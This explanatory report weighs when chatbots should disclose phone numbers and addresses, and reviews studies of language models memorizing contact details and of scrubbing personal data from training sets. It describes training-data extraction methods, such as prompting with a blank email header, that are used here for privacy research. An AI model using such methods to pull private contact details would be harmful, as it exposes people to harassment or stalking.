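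All three surveys predate ChatGPT, so their respondents could not say what they think of chatbots that give out phone numbers. A new survey could ask, but developers would learn little from a single question such as "Are you worried that AI will reveal your phone number?" Martin and Nissenbaum (2015) showed in *Measuring Privacy* that people's ratings of how sensitive information is, and of how concerned they are, depend on the context and how the information is used. One respondent might imagine a stalker getting the number and another a delivery driver, but the survey would count both answers in the same percentage.

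A well-designed survey can establish what people expect when they post a number, which developers need to know to work out the norms of a setting. It can't establish how often disclosure leads to harassment. Majority approval also doesn't justify putting a minority in danger. Even if 95 percent of people didn't mind a chatbot including their home address in an answer, doing so could still endanger someone in the other 5 percent who has a violent former partner.

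### When silence does harm

Refusing to give out a number can also do harm. Businesses, officials and journalists publish numbers because they want calls, and the callers may need something urgently. OpenMined's *Scrambling Memorized Info in GPT-2* points out that a restaurant's phone number looks just like a private one, and concludes that removing all numbers and addresses from a model would probably be too restrictive. A customer who can't get an airline's real number from a chatbot may also search elsewhere and find one planted by fraudsters.

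Complaints are a poor guide to the harm done by withholding a published number, just as they are to correct disclosures. A reporter doesn't hear from a source who gave up trying to reach them, and the source may never learn that the reporter had published a number.

The trade-off can be written down. Let *p* be the chance that the owner would not want this person to have the number, *H* the harm if the chatbot gives it out against the owner's wishes, and *B* the benefit lost if the chatbot withholds it when the owner would have been glad of the call. Giving it out is better on average when

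(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*, or equivalently *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, the chatbot should give the number out only when *p* is below 1 percent. A clinic's number easily meets this test, but a private person's home address almost never does, because the harm *H* may be someone's death.

The search engine argument raises the threshold only if ill-intentioned people are better at finding numbers than everyone else. If both groups are equally likely to find the number without the chatbot, both sides of the inequality shrink by the same proportion and the threshold stays at 1 percent. Suppose instead that 90 percent of ill-intentioned people would find it, but only half of the others would. The threshold then rises to about 5 percent, which would justify giving out more numbers, but not all of them.

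### Four examples

The table applies the same factors to four invented cases.

| | Clinic's front desk | Reporter's tip line | Private number in an old forum post | Home address of someone hiding from an abuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation | A person at work | A private person | A private person in danger |
| Sender and intended recipients | The clinic, to anyone who needs care | The reporter, to anyone with information | The seller, to forum members | A land registry or data broker, against the person's wishes |
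| Transmission principle | None to speak of | Use it to pass on information | Use it for this sale | Legal duty, or payment to the broker |
| Effort without a chatbot | Seconds | Seconds or minutes | Possibly hours | A few dollars if a broker has it, otherwise a great deal |
| What combining facts adds | Nothing | Little | The seller's real name | The person's new name, town and street |
| If the detail is old or wrong | A patient loses time | A source confides in a stranger | A stranger gets the calls | The abuser turns up at another family's door |
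| Cost of silence | High | High | Low | Low |

A chatbot should give out the clinic's number. It isn't a personal contact detail, but a crude filter would still block it. The remaining risk is that the number is out of date, so the chatbot should take it from the clinic's current website and link to the page.

A language model should also give out a reporter's published tip line, even though the number will attract some abuse, because the reporter knew that when publishing it. Gizmodo's journalist gives out one number freely and treats it rather like a spam inbox. Gemini correctly named him as its owner, but the other chatbots he tested would not say whose it was. When he asked Gemini for his phone number, it refused and suggested two email addresses he had made public. This refusal did little harm because a source could still have reached him by email. His willingness to publish a work number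 doesn't extend to his home address.

The forum number is the hardest to judge, because the seller published it. If a user gives the chatbot a link to the thread and asks for a summary, leaving out the number achieves almost nothing. But if the user supplies only the seller's name, giving out the number would turn a contact for one sale into a general way to reach that person. It would also have little benefit, since the bicycle has presumably been sold. The chatbot should decline and suggest another route, such as messaging the seller through the forum.

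The hidden address is a difficult case because the chatbot can't know that the person is hiding. *Brokering Safety* includes the account of a woman who moved to another city and changed her name, number and career, but whose stalker still found her each time. The article also lists legitimate uses of data brokers, such as journalism, law enforcement and finding lost relatives, so withholding addresses does some harm too. It proposes a registry that would let victims hide their information across all brokers with a single request.

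If a chatbot refused only for people on such a registry, an abuser could infer from the refusal that the person was hiding. To avoid this, developers would have to withhold the home addresses of private people in general. A cousin who had lost touch would then need another way to reach the person. Sherman found that after ChatGPT refused to give him an address, it offered to help him write a message asking the person for it.

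## Completion tests on models whose training data is known

How seriously developers should take these harms depends partly on how often models recall contact details. Researchers can measure this only with models whose training data they can search, because otherwise they don't know which details a model could have memorized. Three studies from 2026 used such models, and their results look contradictory. Subramani and colleagues found that an open model exactly completed 13.6 percent of the personal details in a sample. Luo and colleagues tested other models and got about 1 percent for email addresses, and almost nothing once they excluded prompts that gave away most of the answer. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf and colleagues obtained the 374 real Enron addresses with a prompt that named nobody.

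Much of the contradiction arises because the three teams counted different things. The rest concerns how to tell memorization from a good guess, a problem researchers had already faced in 2022.

### Memorizing an address without linking it to a name

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) drew the distinction behind the verbatim completion test and the association test in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*. They tested three GPT-Neo models on the emails of Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails became a public research collection and later part of the Pile. The researchers excluded addresses at Enron's own domain because these follow an obvious pattern and a model can construct them from the name, which left 3,238 pairs of names and addresses.

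The largest model, with 2.7 billion weights, completed 8.8 percent of the addresses when given the 200 tokens that preceded each one, and 5.5 percent when given 50. The smallest model completed about 1 percent at either length. Repetition also mattered, since the typical address that the largest model completed occurred about 30 times in the training data, while half of all the addresses occurred six times or fewer.

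When a plain prompt gave only a name, no model got more than one address right out of 3,238. The largest model got 40 right when the researchers imitated the layout of the quoted emails in the training data, which suggests that the layout helped more than the name did. As a control, they used the same layout for an equal number of addresses that were not in the training data. The model got 0.19 percent of those right, compared with 1.24 percent of the addresses that were in the training data, so roughly one in six of its correct answers may have been guesses.

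The models guessed email addresses far better when the prompt revealed the domain. After five examples from the same organisation, the largest model got 37 percent of addresses right. A simple program with no training got 47 percent right by copying the most common pattern in the examples.

Huang, Shao and Chang called such models "relatively safe", partly because anyone who can supply the text preceding an address can already read the address. A completion rate therefore doesn't measure how likely a stranger is to get someone's details, though it is evidence of what the weights contain, which another prompt might bring out. The researchers also warned that larger models might leak more.

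### 483 details checked by hand

To make sure their examples were genuine, Subramani and colleagues checked 1,750 strings that pattern-matching software had flagged in the Pile and kept 483. They did this themselves because outside annotators would have seen people's private details. They then gave six Pythia models up to 80 of the tokens that preceded each detail and used greedy decoding to see whether each model completed it.

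The study gives its results as percentages for each type of detail. Turned back into counts, they look like this:

| Model size (weights) | Email addresses (of 214) | Phone numbers (of 142) | IP addresses (of 127) | All (of 483) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 2 | 6 | 13 (2.7%) |
| 410 million | 18 | 5 | 9 | 32 (6.6%) |
| 1 billion | 27 | 3 | 10 | 40 (8.3%) |
| 1.4 billion | 35 | 3 | 15 | 53 (11.0%) |
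| 2.8 billion | 42 | 2 | 18 | 62 (12.8%) |
| 6.9 billion | 42 | 6 | 18 | 66 (13.7%) |

(The study rounds the last figure down to 13.6.) IP addresses identify devices on the internet, so they aren't contact details. Without them, the largest model completed 48 of 356 details, or about 13 percent, and the smallest completed 7, or 2 percent.

The largest model completed 6 of 142 phone numbers, about 4 percent, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere between 2 and 9 percent. The counts show no trend with model size, at 2, 5, 3, 3, 2 and 6, so any claim from this study that larger models recall more phone numbers relies on a difference of a few numbers. For email addresses, the count clearly rises with size up to 2.8 billion weights, then stays at 42.

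The researchers also scored near misses. Their similarity score starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of single characters that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the true string:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the true string).

If the output is longer than the true string, the score uses the stretch of output that matches it best. Suppose Tilda Brackenmoor's invented phone number is 555-0142 and the model writes 555-0143. One of eight characters is wrong, so the score is 1 − 1/8, or 0.88. If her invented email address is tilda.brackenmoor@planning.example and the model writes info@planning.example, the edit distance is 14 and the true address has 34 characters, so the score is 1 − 14/34, or 0.59.

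Both outputs score well, but one reaches a stranger's phone and the other a general mailbox, so an average score is a poor measure of how often a model exposes anyone. Even the smallest model averaged more than 0.3 on email addresses, but it completed only 5 of 214. Subramani and colleagues argue that a partial match can still do harm, because the last three characters of an address may reveal which country someone lives in. That is true, but those characters are also among the easiest to guess.

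The same caution applies to their results on prompt length. The largest model's average score fell as they cut the prompt from 80 tokens to 40, 20 and 10, but it was still 0.34 at 10 tokens. They take this to mean that short prompts pose a severe risk, but some of that score must come from common endings and domains. The model scored about as well halfway through training as it did at the end.

For phone numbers without the +1 prefix, the largest model got the area code right in 12 of 61 cases and the whole number in only 2. A model can infer an area code from the name of a town or from another number on the page. The researchers did not test any details that were absent from the training data, so their results don't show whether the model memorized the area codes or inferred them.

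### How much of the answer the prompt gives away

Luo and colleagues tried to make that separation. They tested three mGPT models, the largest with 13 billion weights, which were trained to handle dozens of languages on mC4, a public collection of web pages. Across 32 languages, they found about 48,750 passages where they could tie one email address and one phone number to one named person.

The cue overlap for each passage is the longest run of characters common to the prompt and the target, as a share of the target's length. It is computed after all text is converted to lower case and punctuation is removed. For an email address, the overlap is calculated separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain, ignoring the ending such as ".com", and the two results are averaged, weighted by the length of each part.

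Take Brackenmoor's address again, with a prompt that contains only her name. The part before the @ sign becomes "tildabrackenmoor", and all 16 of its characters are in the prompt, so its overlap is 1. The domain is "planning", which shares no run longer than one letter with her name, so its overlap is 1/8. The weighted average is

(16 × 1 + 8 × 1/8) ÷ (16 + 8) = 17/24 ≈ 0.71.

If the prompt also mentions the planning office, the overlap rises to 1, and a model can assemble the whole address from the prompt. If Tilda Brackenmoor had instead chosen kestrel58@planning.example, her name would give an overlap of only 3/17, or 0.18, and no one could derive "kestrel58" from it by applying a naming pattern.

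In the verbatim completion test, the researchers supplied the 100 tokens before each detail. The largest model completed 527 email addresses, or 1.08 percent, and 118 phone numbers, or about 0.23 percent. The smallest, with 560 million weights, completed 111 email addresses and 17 phone numbers. Most of the details that the largest model completed closely resembled text in the prompt. Overlap with the prompt averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it completed and 0.50 for those it missed, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. Often, a fax number or extension that differed by one or two digits appeared just before the phone number. Half of the 118 phone numbers came from French pages, where such near-duplicates were common.

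When the researchers kept only the email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the completion rate fell almost to zero in every language. They write that phone numbers were completed only at high overlap, but their breakdown by language includes two exceptions, an English number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish number with 0.33. That makes two possible cases of real recall in nearly 49,000 attempts.

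The association test produced even less. In about 292,500 prompts that contained a name, and sometimes another detail about the person, the largest model gave the correct email address 172 times. Of those, 143 were Gmail addresses, usually a plain combination of first and last name. The dozen phone numbers it got right were all Russian, and each prompt included an email address containing the number's digits.

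Free generation was harder to interpret. The researchers asked for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone and collected 20,000 outputs for each language and type. The largest model wrote 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers that they counted as real, less than 0.3 percent of what it produced in each case. Luo and colleagues consider this negligible, and many of the phone numbers could be coincidental matches. If one in every 350 possible numbers occurs in the collection, random digits will match at about that rate.

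The most convincing evidence comes from a control group of 16,826 details that were not in the training data. At any given level of overlap, the models got these unseen details right about as often as the ones they had trained on. If training on an address had helped the models much, their success rates on the two groups would have differed.

### Real addresses from a blank email header

Makhlouf and colleagues studied seven models trained on the Pile, with 70 million to 6 billion weights. They compiled a reference list of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear both in the original Enron emails and in the Pile's version of them. They then collected 315,000 outputs and counted only the contact details on the list.

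This check made a large difference. An earlier study had reported 245 email addresses from one of the models, GPT-Neo-1.3B, without separating real from invented ones. When Makhlouf and colleagues repeated the study, the model wrote an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 27 were on the list. Only 15 of the 939 apparent phone numbers were on the list.

An email header with every field empty worked much better. This prompt produced the 374 addresses from GPT-J-6B, along with an average of 76 listed phone numbers. Opening words taken from real training emails raised the number of addresses only to 413, but more than doubled the average for phone numbers, to 180. The blank header probably works because it looks like the start of the emails the model trained on.

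Larger models wrote many more listed addresses. The four Pythia models in this study share the same training data and design, and range from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. With a blank header, they wrote an average of 1, 6, 88 and 263 listed addresses, from smallest to largest. The larger models also invented fewer addresses for each real one. Listed addresses made up 0.3 percent of the email addresses the smallest model wrote, compared with 4.1 percent for the 1.4-billion model and 7.5 percent for GPT-J.

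Repetition had an even stronger effect. The next table pools the results from all models and prompts and shows how many of the listed details the models produced at least once.

| Copies in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
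| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phone numbers: 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| More than that | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

The rates barely change between one and five copies, though memorization would be expected to raise them. Many of these rare details may be lucky guesses. Employees of one company often have phone numbers with the same first six digits, which leaves only 10,000 possible endings, so a model that has learned the shared digits will sometimes write another employee's number by chance.

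In the bottom row, the models produced a quarter of the phone numbers that they had seen most often. Luck can't explain this, because nothing in a name or a header predicts the last four digits of a phone number. This is the best evidence in the three studies that language models memorize phone numbers. The same row is more ambiguous for email addresses. A model that has often seen someone's name will write that name more often, and it can then build the address from the company's pattern without having memorized the address. Some of the most repeated details probably also belong to departments or newsletters rather than to a particular person.

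### Why the results differ

The Enron result is the smallest of the three relative to the number of details available to find. GPT-J's 374 addresses are 0.43 percent of the reference list, a lower rate than the 1.08 percent of targets that the largest mGPT model completed, although the raw count sounds more alarming. The comparison is rough because prompting with a blank header doesn't target any particular address.

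Model size can't explain the gap between 13.6 percent and 1 percent, since the mGPT model is nearly twice as large as the Pythia one. The choice of samples probably explains much of it. Subramani and colleagues drew their sample from every match in the Pile, so an address that occurs a thousand times was a thousand times as likely to be drawn as one that occurs once. Their sample therefore overrepresents frequently repeated details, which models memorize best. Luo and colleagues kept only passages about one identifiable person, which would exclude many of the software notices and mailing-list footers copied from one web page to another. Neither team reports how often the details it tested occurred in the training data, so nobody can check this explanation directly. The mGPT models also had to learn dozens of languages, which may have left less room for memorizing individual strings.

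Clues in the prompt also affect how often models complete contact details. The two completion studies differ on almost everything except the ratio between the types of detail. The largest Pythia model completed email addresses 4.6 times as often as phone numbers, and the largest mGPT model 4.7 times as often. Email addresses tend to contain names and employers mentioned in the preceding text, and phone numbers don't. In the Enron study, where most prompts named nobody, the models recovered a larger share of the phone numbers overall (4.0 percent) than of the email addresses (2.1 percent). This is what one would expect if clues in the prompt are the reason models complete email addresses more often in completion tests.

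A blank header has almost zero cue overlap, so clues in the prompt can't account for the 374 addresses. But the model may supply its own clue by filling in a common name as the sender and then deriving the address from it. Huang, Shao and Chang had excluded Enron's own domain to avoid this. Makhlouf and colleagues included it, and acknowledge that some of the addresses may have come from the company's naming pattern.

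Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on the Enron emails. In the completion test, it got 333 addresses right. The average overlap was 0.77 for these addresses and 0.55 for the ones it missed, a much smaller difference than for mGPT. Given only names, it got 28 addresses right across four wordings, half of them at general email providers such as Hotmail. Clues helped here too, but they seem to have mattered less on a collection full of repeated signatures.

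### What each side would need to show

The case for widespread memorization needs a control group. Subramani and colleagues could calculate the cue overlap for their 48 completed email addresses and phone numbers, and test the same models on similar details from pages published after the Pile. With only six phone numbers, they could read the prompts to see whether a fax number reveals each one. Makhlouf and colleagues already have the material for a control, because the Pile's makers cleaned and deduplicated the Enron emails, leaving some addresses in the original collection but not in the training data. GPT-J is guessing if it also writes many of those addresses.

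A test can provide evidence against memorization only if it has been shown to detect memorization. Looking only at low-overlap examples leaves out addresses made from their owners' names, which a model can memorize like any other string. High overlap doesn't rule out memorization. Suppose a page contains nine of a number's ten digits, so a random guess at the last digit is right one time in ten. If a model is right half the time on numbers from its training data and one time in ten on unseen ones, it has memorized something, even though the overlap is 0.9 in both cases. Luo and colleagues made this comparison for mGPT and found almost no difference, so their conclusion is persuasive for those models. It doesn't extend to the Enron emails, where memorization is more likely, because they report only averages for GPT-J.

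In a better experiment, researchers would plant invented email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, some guessable and some not, with a known number of copies of each. They could then hold the overlap constant and measure the effect of each additional copy.

### Whether a correct guess does less harm

Makhlouf and colleagues count a detail as exposed whether the model copied it or followed a pattern. That is right from the owner's point of view. If an angry resident asks a chatbot for Brackenmoor's email address and gets the correct one, Brackenmoor receives the same message whether the model recalled her address or built it from her name.

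But a guess usually adds less to what the resident could have done alone. He could look up a colleague's address on the county website and apply the same pattern, as the simple program did in 2022. Recall adds most when nobody could have worked out the detail, as with kestrel58. People sometimes choose such an address so that strangers can't guess it from their name. Low-overlap results therefore better measure how much training adds to the danger, even though they leave out many of the correct answers users would see.

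The right remedy also depends on whether the model recalled the address or constructed it. Deleting Brackenmoor's email address from the training data won't stop a model from constructing it if her colleagues' addresses remain. A refusal or an output filter can cover both cases. A model that produces the right ten-digit phone number from a name alone, however, has almost certainly recalled it or found it by search. The same should hold for street addresses, but none of the three studies tested any.

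### Newer models and more ordinary prompts

GPT-J dates from 2021 and Pythia from 2023, and the largest model in the three studies has 13 billion parameters. None of the tested models had chat training, so they treated every prompt as text to continue and could not refuse. Their completion rates therefore don't estimate how often a current chatbot gives out a phone number.

Some newer studies test open models with published training data, though mostly on general text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three models, including OLMo 3 32B, and checked every output against the full training data. When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document, 9 to 14 percent of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. The rate was below 1 percent for everyday sentences that didn't occur in the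 data, and 1.4 to 2.8 percent for sentences on subjects close to the training data. A verbatim completion test therefore greatly overstates how often ordinary prompts make these models reproduce training text.

With no prompt at all, however, 41 percent of OLMo 3's outputs contained such a run, mostly from coding exercises and other code. This fits the blank-header result, since a model given little or no context tends to write what it has seen most often. For models trained on Enron's emails, that includes employees' addresses, and for OLMo 3 it is largely code. Barmina and colleagues tested only models without chat training and warn that such training could raise or lower the rates.

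Tests of newer models need controls at least as much as tests of older ones, because newer models are better at predicting text they have never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) that a correct completion is evidence of memorization only if the model assigns it a higher probability than it assigns to comparable text from outside the training data. Barmina and colleagues cite one of that team's results for OLMo 2 32B. The model reproduced 0.74 percent of 50-token endings from its training data and 0.02 percent from unseen passages, so chance explains almost none of the correct completions. But when the endings were 10 tokens long, which is much closer to the length of contact details, the model reproduced unseen endings about a quarter as often as endings from its training data.

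Of the newer models, only the Hubble models provide a controlled test of contact details. Wei and colleagues planted biographies in the training data, some from real court records and others made up, and each made-up biography included an invented email address. For the made-up biographies repeated most often, their 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the correct address from 15 similar candidates 86 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for guessing. Writing the address unaided is harder, but the models could also do this with high accuracy, even when the prompt revealed little about the person.

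The researchers also trained models on biographies in many wordings instead of exact copies. At high repetition, the larger of these models was better at supplying details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. If this holds for real pages, a model may be more likely to give Brackenmoor's number when asked for it by name if the number appears on a staff page, in a conference programme and in a forum thread than if one page repeats it. Results for email addresses may not apply to phone numbers, however, because each made-up biography also contained a long random identifier, and the models trained on exact copies could not write it when the prompt gave only the name, even after hundreds of copies.

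## Experiments with removing contact details before training

Removing contact details before training seems the simplest remedy, because a model can't recall a phone number that was never in its training data. The software has to find these details among billions of pages without deleting text that only resembles them, and it will miss some. Experiments on email addresses suggest that how many addresses a developer removes affects how easily a model reveals those left in the data.

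### Patterns, rules and trained detectors

The method of finding contact details that requires the least computation is a regular expression, a pattern that describes the shape of a string. For a US phone number, the pattern might be three digits, three more and then four, with optional brackets, dots or hyphens. It matches Tilda Brackenmoor's invented number when the area code is included, but it also matches a ten-digit part number.

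Rules can remove some of the false matches. In their audit of the Pile, Subramani and colleagues rejected a match if its area code didn't exist, if the preceding text contained hardly any letters, or if a word such as "ISBN", "patent" or "tracking" appeared in the 20 characters before it. They also excluded common fake numbers such as 123-456-7890. These rules can also discard real numbers. "Appeal" is on the list of warning words, so if the county's page said "To appeal, call" before Brackenmoor's number, the software would ignore the number.

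A trained detector is a model that uses the surrounding words to label each piece of text as part of a phone number, a name, an address or none of these. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used free tool, combines such models with pattern matching.

Once the software finds a phone number, it can delete the number, replace it with a placeholder or drop the whole page. A placeholder has an advantage over deletion, because a model that often sees a placeholder where a phone number belongs should learn to write it there instead of inventing digits. Replacing the number with random digits would be a mistake, since they may be someone else's number.

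### What masking every match would destroy

The Pile audit shows how much harder phone numbers are to find than email addresses. The researchers checked 250 matches of each type by hand to estimate how many matches in the whole collection were real.

| | Matches | Expected to be real | Other strings | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 3,766,499 | 77% |
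| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 997,530 | 22% |
| The same with the +1 prefix | 172,326 | 28,987 | 143,339 | 17% |

A developer who masked every match in the second row would wrongly mask about 3.6 other strings for each real phone number. For email addresses, the developer would wrongly mask about 0.3 other strings for each real address. The 22 percent figure is based on only 250 checked matches, so it could easily be off by five points.

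At five tokens each, a million strings make up only about 0.001 percent of a collection of 383 billion tokens. But the damage would be concentrated in computer code, catalogues and tables, where the exact digits matter. For example, 2147483647 is the largest value a common type of integer can hold, but it also looks like a Dallas phone number. The researchers' rules make an exception for that number, but they can't cover every such constant.

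These percentages measure precision, the share of matches that are real. The audit did not measure the share of real details that the software finds. This share is usually called recall, but the rest of this section calls it the "detection rate" to avoid confusion with a model's recall of a number. To measure it, someone would have to mark every phone number in a sample of text. If the audit's estimate is right, the Pile has one US or Canadian phone number without the prefix per 1.4 million tokens, so that person would have to read roughly ten novels' worth of text to find one.

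An earlier audit suggests that the missing figure matters. In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (2023), Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues ran Presidio on the Pile and found 23.2 million apparent phone numbers. They did not check those matches, but they checked 200 from another web collection, C4, found that 95.5 percent were real, and expected similar accuracy on the Pile. That would mean about 22 million phone numbers in the Pile, some 70 times the later estimate. Presidio also looks for other countries' numbers, and it may well be less accurate on the Pile's code and academic papers than on ordinary web pages. Still, if even 2 percent of its matches are real, the Pile contains more phone numbers than the later audit estimated.

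### How many details a trained detector finds

On C4, patterns alone had a precision of 67.5 percent for phone numbers and 74.5 percent for email addresses, while Presidio reached 95.5 and 99 percent. Developers of large collections have still relied on patterns. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open collection of three trillion tokens, describes Presidio as too slow for that much text.

Slow detection is becoming a weaker excuse for leaving contact details in training data. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free detector of personal data. It is also meant for use on AI training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). The filter has 1.5 billion weights but uses only 50 million of them for each token. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active weight, and training on it takes about six.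 By that rule of thumb, running the filter over a training collection takes about 0.2 percent of the computation needed to train an 8-billion-weight model on the same text.

The filter's developers also measured its detection rate on text they had generated with the details already marked. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) report that it found 98 percent of the labelled tokens in a public test collection. It did much worse on short English examples designed to test how much it relies on clues such as "This is my home landline number".

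| | Clue before the detail | Clue after it | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Postal addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |

The no-clue examples contained only the detail, so they are harder to filter than most web pages. But a staff directory that lists "Tilda Brackenmoor, Planning" and then ten digits is not much easier. Even with the clue in front, the filter found only 72 to 82 percent of personal details, across all types, in eleven other languages, compared with 96 percent in English.

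Home addresses can do the most harm of any contact detail, and software is worst at finding them. *Dolma* did not attempt to detect them. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) also reports, from a different test, that scrubbing software caught email addresses easily but missed nearly half of the mentions of places. The software also mistook some medication doses for dates of birth and masked them. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Lukas and colleagues as evidence that scrubbing reduces leaks from fine-tuned models but may not end them.

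### What developers remove

Developers of open collections usually mask email addresses but often leave phone numbers in. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens that they built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. They replace email addresses with dummy ones but decided against searching for phone numbers because too many matches would be false.

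Masking email addresses is relatively easy, but a pattern can still miss some. In *is this published dataset finished PII process too?*, a discussion on FineWeb's download page, kimcando (2024) pointed out that an email address in capital letters was unmasked. One of FineWeb's makers confirmed that the pattern didn't cover capital letters and promised to fix it. A precision check can't find such a gap because it covers only the text the pattern matched, so a developer has to look for missed addresses as well.

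The *Dolma* team searched for phone numbers, masking contact details on web pages with up to five matches and dropping pages with more. Dropping whole pages makes sense because a page with hundreds of numbers is often a leaked list. Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues examined the 100 documents in C4 with the most matches and found that 31 were lists of mobile numbers with their owners' names, and 8 were voter lists with names and addresses.

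Masking affected only one in 5,000 of *Dolma*'s web documents and made no measurable difference to models trained on the result. That may be partly because it missed so many contact details. The audit of C4 implies one email address for every 40 documents, a much higher rate. *Dolma*'s other filters may have already removed most contact details, but according to Subramani and colleagues, *Dolma* used an older set of patterns that can't detect phone numbers with the +1 prefix. Nearly everything those patterns flagged as a phone number in the Pile was something else.

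The same institute, the Allen Institute for AI, later released *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of models trained on about six trillion tokens. Three quarters of the data come from web pages, and the published steps for cleaning those pages do not include masking contact details. For PDF files, the developers used language models to judge whether each file contained personal information and whether it was a type of document meant for the public. A conference paper with its authors' names and employers could stay, but a bank statement with the same facts would be removed. This filter excluded 4.9 percent of the PDF files. The rule resembles contextual integrity applied to whole documents, and its advantage is that it does not depend on matching text patterns. However, it would keep a public staff directory and every phone number in it.

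*Apertus* (2025) masked email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, but not phone numbers, in a training collection that covers more than 1,800 languages. It left mathematical text and code unmasked because of false matches. It also dropped pages from websites that later told AI companies' crawlers to stay away, which removed about 8 percent of the English tokens. Dropping pages also protects phone numbers and home addresses, but only if the website's owner blocks crawlers, which Brackenmoor can't do on the county's site.

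*Apertus* also uses a safeguard during training called Goldfish loss, which leaves about one token in 50 out of the loss calculation so that the model can't learn long passages in full. It gives little protection to something as short as a phone number. If the omitted tokens are spread evenly, all four tokens in Brackenmoor's number stay in the calculation 92 percent of the time (0.98⁴).

CSCS (2026) announced that the Swiss institutions released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* explains that the developers continued training the existing models on trillions of additional tokens, so the new version began with whatever the old one had memorized. The use policy quoted in *Apertus*, a thread on an open-source forum, warns that the model may output personal data. The developers promise a regularly updated file that users can install to filter from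 the output any personal details that people have asked to have deleted.

Slower tools are practical for smaller collections. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which describes a collection of posts and comments, ran Presidio over 2.7 million pieces of text and masked 3,240 apparent phone numbers and 2,176 email addresses.

Companies with closed models disclose less. Google says it filtered "certain personal information" out of the training data for *VaultGemma* (2025), an open model trained on the same data as its earlier Gemma 2, but it doesn't list the types or say how many items it removed. OpenAI has published its detector's error rates, which is more useful. De Bourcy and colleagues also mention an internal version of the detector that separates private details from public ones, such as a head of state's official residence, but they don't say how many phone numbers OpenAI has removed from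 its own training data.

### How removing some addresses affects the others

Every detector misses some contact details, so developers need to know what happens to those that remain in the training data. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tested this with email addresses. Their main experiments used GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on Wikipedia articles into which they had inserted addresses from the Enron emails. Each address appeared exactly once, and the model had not produced any of them before fine-tuning.

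To see what a fine-tuned model had memorized, the researchers gave it 25,000 ten-token snippets of unrelated web text. They had it generate 256 tokens after each and searched the output for the inserted addresses. They did not design any of the prompts to elicit a particular person's address.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-2 XL, the first on a tenth of the addresses, the next on those and another tenth, and so on. When the models sampled each token from the 40 most probable, the copy trained on half of the addresses revealed 57 of them, and the copy trained on all of them revealed 283. If the number revealed had grown in proportion to the number of addresses, it would have been 114. Adding addresses also exposed more of the earlier ones. The copy trained on the full set revealed about 7.5 times as many of the first tenth as the copy trained on that tenth alone.

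Many of the addresses share a first name, a surname or a domain, so training on one helps the model write parts of another. A model trained on more email addresses may also simply write more of them, and so produce more real ones even if it remembers each no better. An association test, in which the model is prompted for one particular person's address, would help to separate these explanations.

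The researchers also saved a copy of the model after every tenth of its training and tested each copy. They could not extract some addresses soon after the model had trained on them but could extract them later, even though the addresses hadn't appeared in the training data again. The researchers call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of what they extracted.

They suspected that later text with similar names was responsible. Suppose a model trains on Tilda Brackenmoor's email address but memorizes it too weakly to write it. If the model later trains on text about other people called Tilda, it becomes more likely to start an address with "tilda", and what it retained of the original may be enough for it to complete the rest.

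To test this, the researchers took 177 addresses that had surfaced late, removed the text with matching names from the latest stretch of training, and repeated that stretch. Afterward, only 10 of the addresses could still be extracted. Some of the others would have disappeared anyway, because any change to the training text can affect which addresses can be extracted. In a separate test with four addresses, the researchers replaced the later text with other text from the same collection, and the address surfaced in 36 percent of the trials. At that rate, about 63 of the 177 would have survived an arbitrary change. Four addresses are a small basis for comparison, but the gap between 63 and 10 suggests that the names matter.

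In one experiment, the researchers extracted addresses with greedy decoding, deleted them from the data, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again without them and repeated the same prompts. This is exact unlearning applied to the fine-tuning stage. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others. The researchers deleted those too, and after four rounds the prompts produced no more. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs do not explain this, because five models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer addresses.

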